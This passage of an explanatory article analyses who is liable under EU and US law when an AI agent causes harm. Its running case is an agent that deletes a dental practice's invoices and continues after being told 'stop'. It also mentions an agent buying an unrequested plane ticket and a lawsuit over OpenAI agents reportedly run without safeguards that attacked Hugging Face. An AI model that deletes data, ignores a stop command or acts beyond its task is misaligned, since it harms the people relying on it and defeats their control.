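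The EU has replaced its 1985 rules on defective products. The new Product Liability Directive covers software, including cloud software, that a company places on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Several of the directive's rules are unfavourable to developers:

- In deciding whether a product is defective, a court considers the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. For a hosted model, these could include popular scaffolds.
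- If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that its product was defective. The developer has the text of every call, so this could matter a great deal.
- A company cannot escape by contract. The "as is" clauses and liability caps in API terms have no effect on a victim's claim under the directive.
- A manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because someone else contributed to the accident. A developer could not reduce its payment by blaming the volunteers for leaving out a confirmation step.

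The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who publish a scaffold on GitHub are not liable under it. A nonprofit such as the OpenClaw Foundation will usually be exempt too, according to the directive's introductory notes, unless it supplies the software commercially. If a company builds the volunteers' code into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in that code.

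When a company sells an agent that runs on another company's model, both companies could be liable. The seller is the manufacturer of the agent, and the model could count as a component. If both are liable, the victim can collect full damages from either. Liability is less clear when a volunteer's scaffold connects to a model through a public API. The victim would have to show that the model was a defective product by itself, and the model's developer could reply that it only supplied text.

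The directive is much narrower in who can claim and for what. Only natural persons can claim, so a dental practice that is a company cannot. The directive covers destroyed data only if the victim did not use the data for professional purposes, so even a dentist who owns the practice personally would have no claim for the invoices.

Suppose the agent had also deleted the bookkeeper's family photographs, and a recovery firm charged $600 to restore them. If the model was defective, the bookkeeper could claim that $600 from the developer without proving carelessness. The dental practice would have no claim for its $20,000, even though the same burst of deletions caused both losses.

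The new rules' starting date creates a further problem for hosted models. Each physical item reaches the market separately, but a hosted model released in November 2026 may serve millions of customers for another year, and the courts may have to decide whether the old or the new rules apply to it.

### American accident law

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so courts mostly apply state law on negligence, defective products and agency.

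#### The operator

Agency law covers employees, but software cannot be a legal agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so the bookkeeper could no more blame the software than a spreadsheet. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's argument that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about a refund, and made the airline pay.

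An agent can also commit its operator to a contract. Almost every state has adopted a law under which software can make a contract even if no person reviewed it. The operator of the agent that bought a plane ticket to Japan instead of cheesecake ingredients might therefore owe the airline money.

#### The developer

To win a negligence case against the developer, the dental practice would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, acted unreasonably and caused the loss. If a model keeps deleting files after receiving the word "stop", that is decent evidence of a problem. The developer would answer that it never dealt with the practice and that the scaffold should have stopped the loop.

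The claim might fail before a court reaches that argument. Under the economic loss rule, people generally cannot sue a stranger in negligence for lost money unless they also suffered an injury or property damage. Courts have disagreed about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. If it does not, the practice could probably recover only from the bookkeeper, with whom it had a contract.

A strict product liability claim would succeed only if the court accepted that the model is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI go ahead, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. This early ruling concerned a finished app built by one company, so it is weak support for treating a bare model as a product.

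Other plaintiffs are trying the same approach. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges both negligence and strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a woman sued over the behaviour of a ChatGPT user who she says was stalking her. Her position is closer to the dental practice's because the harm came through someone else's use of the model. But OpenAI built and ran the chatbot in both cases, so neither tests liability when an outsider writes the scaffold.

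In Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, law professor Robin Feldman expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against how a fix would affect the product. For the bookkeeper's agent, that comparison might favour the developer, because adding a stop command to the scaffold would cost less than training the model further.

The developer could also argue that it only supplied a component. A component supplier is usually liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Anthropic takes little part in integrating Claude into OpenClaw. This argument would be harder for OpenAI to make, because it employs OpenClaw's founder.

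#### The maintainer

Strict product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, so it probably wouldn't apply to volunteers. They could still face a negligence claim for publishing a scaffold that deletes files without asking. The same economic loss rule would apply to the practice's claim, and the volunteers could argue that anyone could have read the code or restricted the scaffold's access. A company that sold the same scaffold would face a much greater risk of liability.

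### California and New York

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That description clearly fits the developer and the operator. It probably also fits the maintainer, because the law's definition of AI covers whole systems as well as models.

The victim still has to prove a claim, because AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care, that they did not cause the loss, or that someone else shares the fault. In the bookkeeper's case, the developer could blame the missing confirmation step but could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own.

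California's SB 53 took effect at the same time and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of them must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. All covered developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

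New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Both laws require large developers to publish their safety plans, but New York's gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law gives victims a right to sue over the safety duties. Someone who only writes a scaffold isn't covered by either law, because both define developers by the models they train.

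Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published framework. If OpenAI's framework includes its commitment to test with the best available scaffolds, breaking that commitment could be illegal. A company that promises less is less likely to break its word, so the law may encourage vague promises.

### The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court over the attack on Hugging Face. LASST accuses OpenAI of switching off safeguards and giving its agents tasks they could not solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

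LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private groups challenge unlawful business practices that cost them money or property. LASST argues that it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the attack. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access. The case would not compensate Hugging Face even if LASST won.

In November, four other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. They also seek a court order rather than damages.

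LASST's lawsuit concerns agents that OpenAI ran itself, so applying it to third-party scaffolds is an inference. Because OpenAI trained the model, controlled the scaffold and set the task, a ruling against it might not show which of those roles made it responsible. Choosing the task and turning off safeguards are largely the operator's decisions, so a victory for LASST could strengthen the case against operators. A ruling that OpenAI should have trained the model differently would be more useful to someone suing a developer over a third-party scaffold.

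Anthropic has told investors that the law is unsettled. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that the company expects that customers and users may bring claims over rogue agents. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports Anthropic's warnings that its agents could delete data, that the liability caps in its contracts may not be enforceable or large enough, and that courts have not decided whether an agent's actions are a product, a service or something else. The company also doubts whether an agent's action will always bind the person who deployed it.

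The warning in the prospectus weakens any claim that the API terms have already settled who is responsible. It does not show that Anthropic expects to lose such cases, because companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus.

Federal officials have described their position only in general terms. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" and suggested that the developers or users who instruct them would be liable. He also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result nobody foresaw. The bookkeeper, who asked only for duplicate files to be removed, might raise the same question in court.

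### Who pays for the deleted invoices

| Party | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | Probably pays, under national contract law | Probably pays, for breach of contract or negligence |
| Volunteer maintainers | Exempt from the new directive; a negligence claim under national law would be weak | Probably safe from strict liability; a negligence claim would be weak |
| Developer | No claim under the directive, because the data was professional; national law is uncertain | Uncertain; the economic loss rule may block the claim |
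| A company, if it had sold the scaffold | No claim by the practice under the directive; the bookkeeper might recover under the sales contract | A realistic defendant, especially if it had advertised the scaffold for client records |

The practice's easiest claim is against the bookkeeper, although a court might reduce the award if the practice should have kept its own backup. The bookkeeper could then try to recover from the developer, but would be bound by the API terms, which cap recovery at a year's fees.

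Whether the developer is liable matters most if the bookkeeper cannot pay. Suppose an American court finds the developer liable after all, and assigns 70% of the fault to the bookkeeper, 20% to the developer and 10% to the volunteers. In California, each liable party may have to pay the entire economic loss, so the developer would pay all $20,000 if neither the bookkeeper nor the volunteers had any money. In Arizona, where each party normally pays only its own share, the developer would pay $4,000 and the practice would lose the other $16,000.

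The location of the accident could therefore matter more to the practice than the quality of the scaffold.

### A case with separate parties

A useful American ruling would come from a case in which different people trained the model, wrote the scaffold and ran the agent, and the victim had no contract with the developer. A state's highest court would have to decide whether a hosted model is a product and whether its developer owes a duty of care to strangers whom the model harms through a foreseeable third-party scaffold, though the ruling would bind only that state.

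In Europe, the Court of Justice could decide whether a hosted model becomes a component of any scaffold that connects to its public API. A ruling would clarify the model developer's liability for injuries and private data. It would not help the dental practice, because the directive excludes professional data whoever the manufacturer is.

A statute could cover more of the problem. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Congress is drafting bills and that experts doubt whether existing law covers rogue agents. To settle the bookkeeper's case, a federal law would need to specify who pays the victim first, when that party can recover from the developer, and whether unpaid maintainers are exempt. It would also have to make deleted business data a recoverable loss. Otherwise, the practice might still have a claim only against the bookkeeper.
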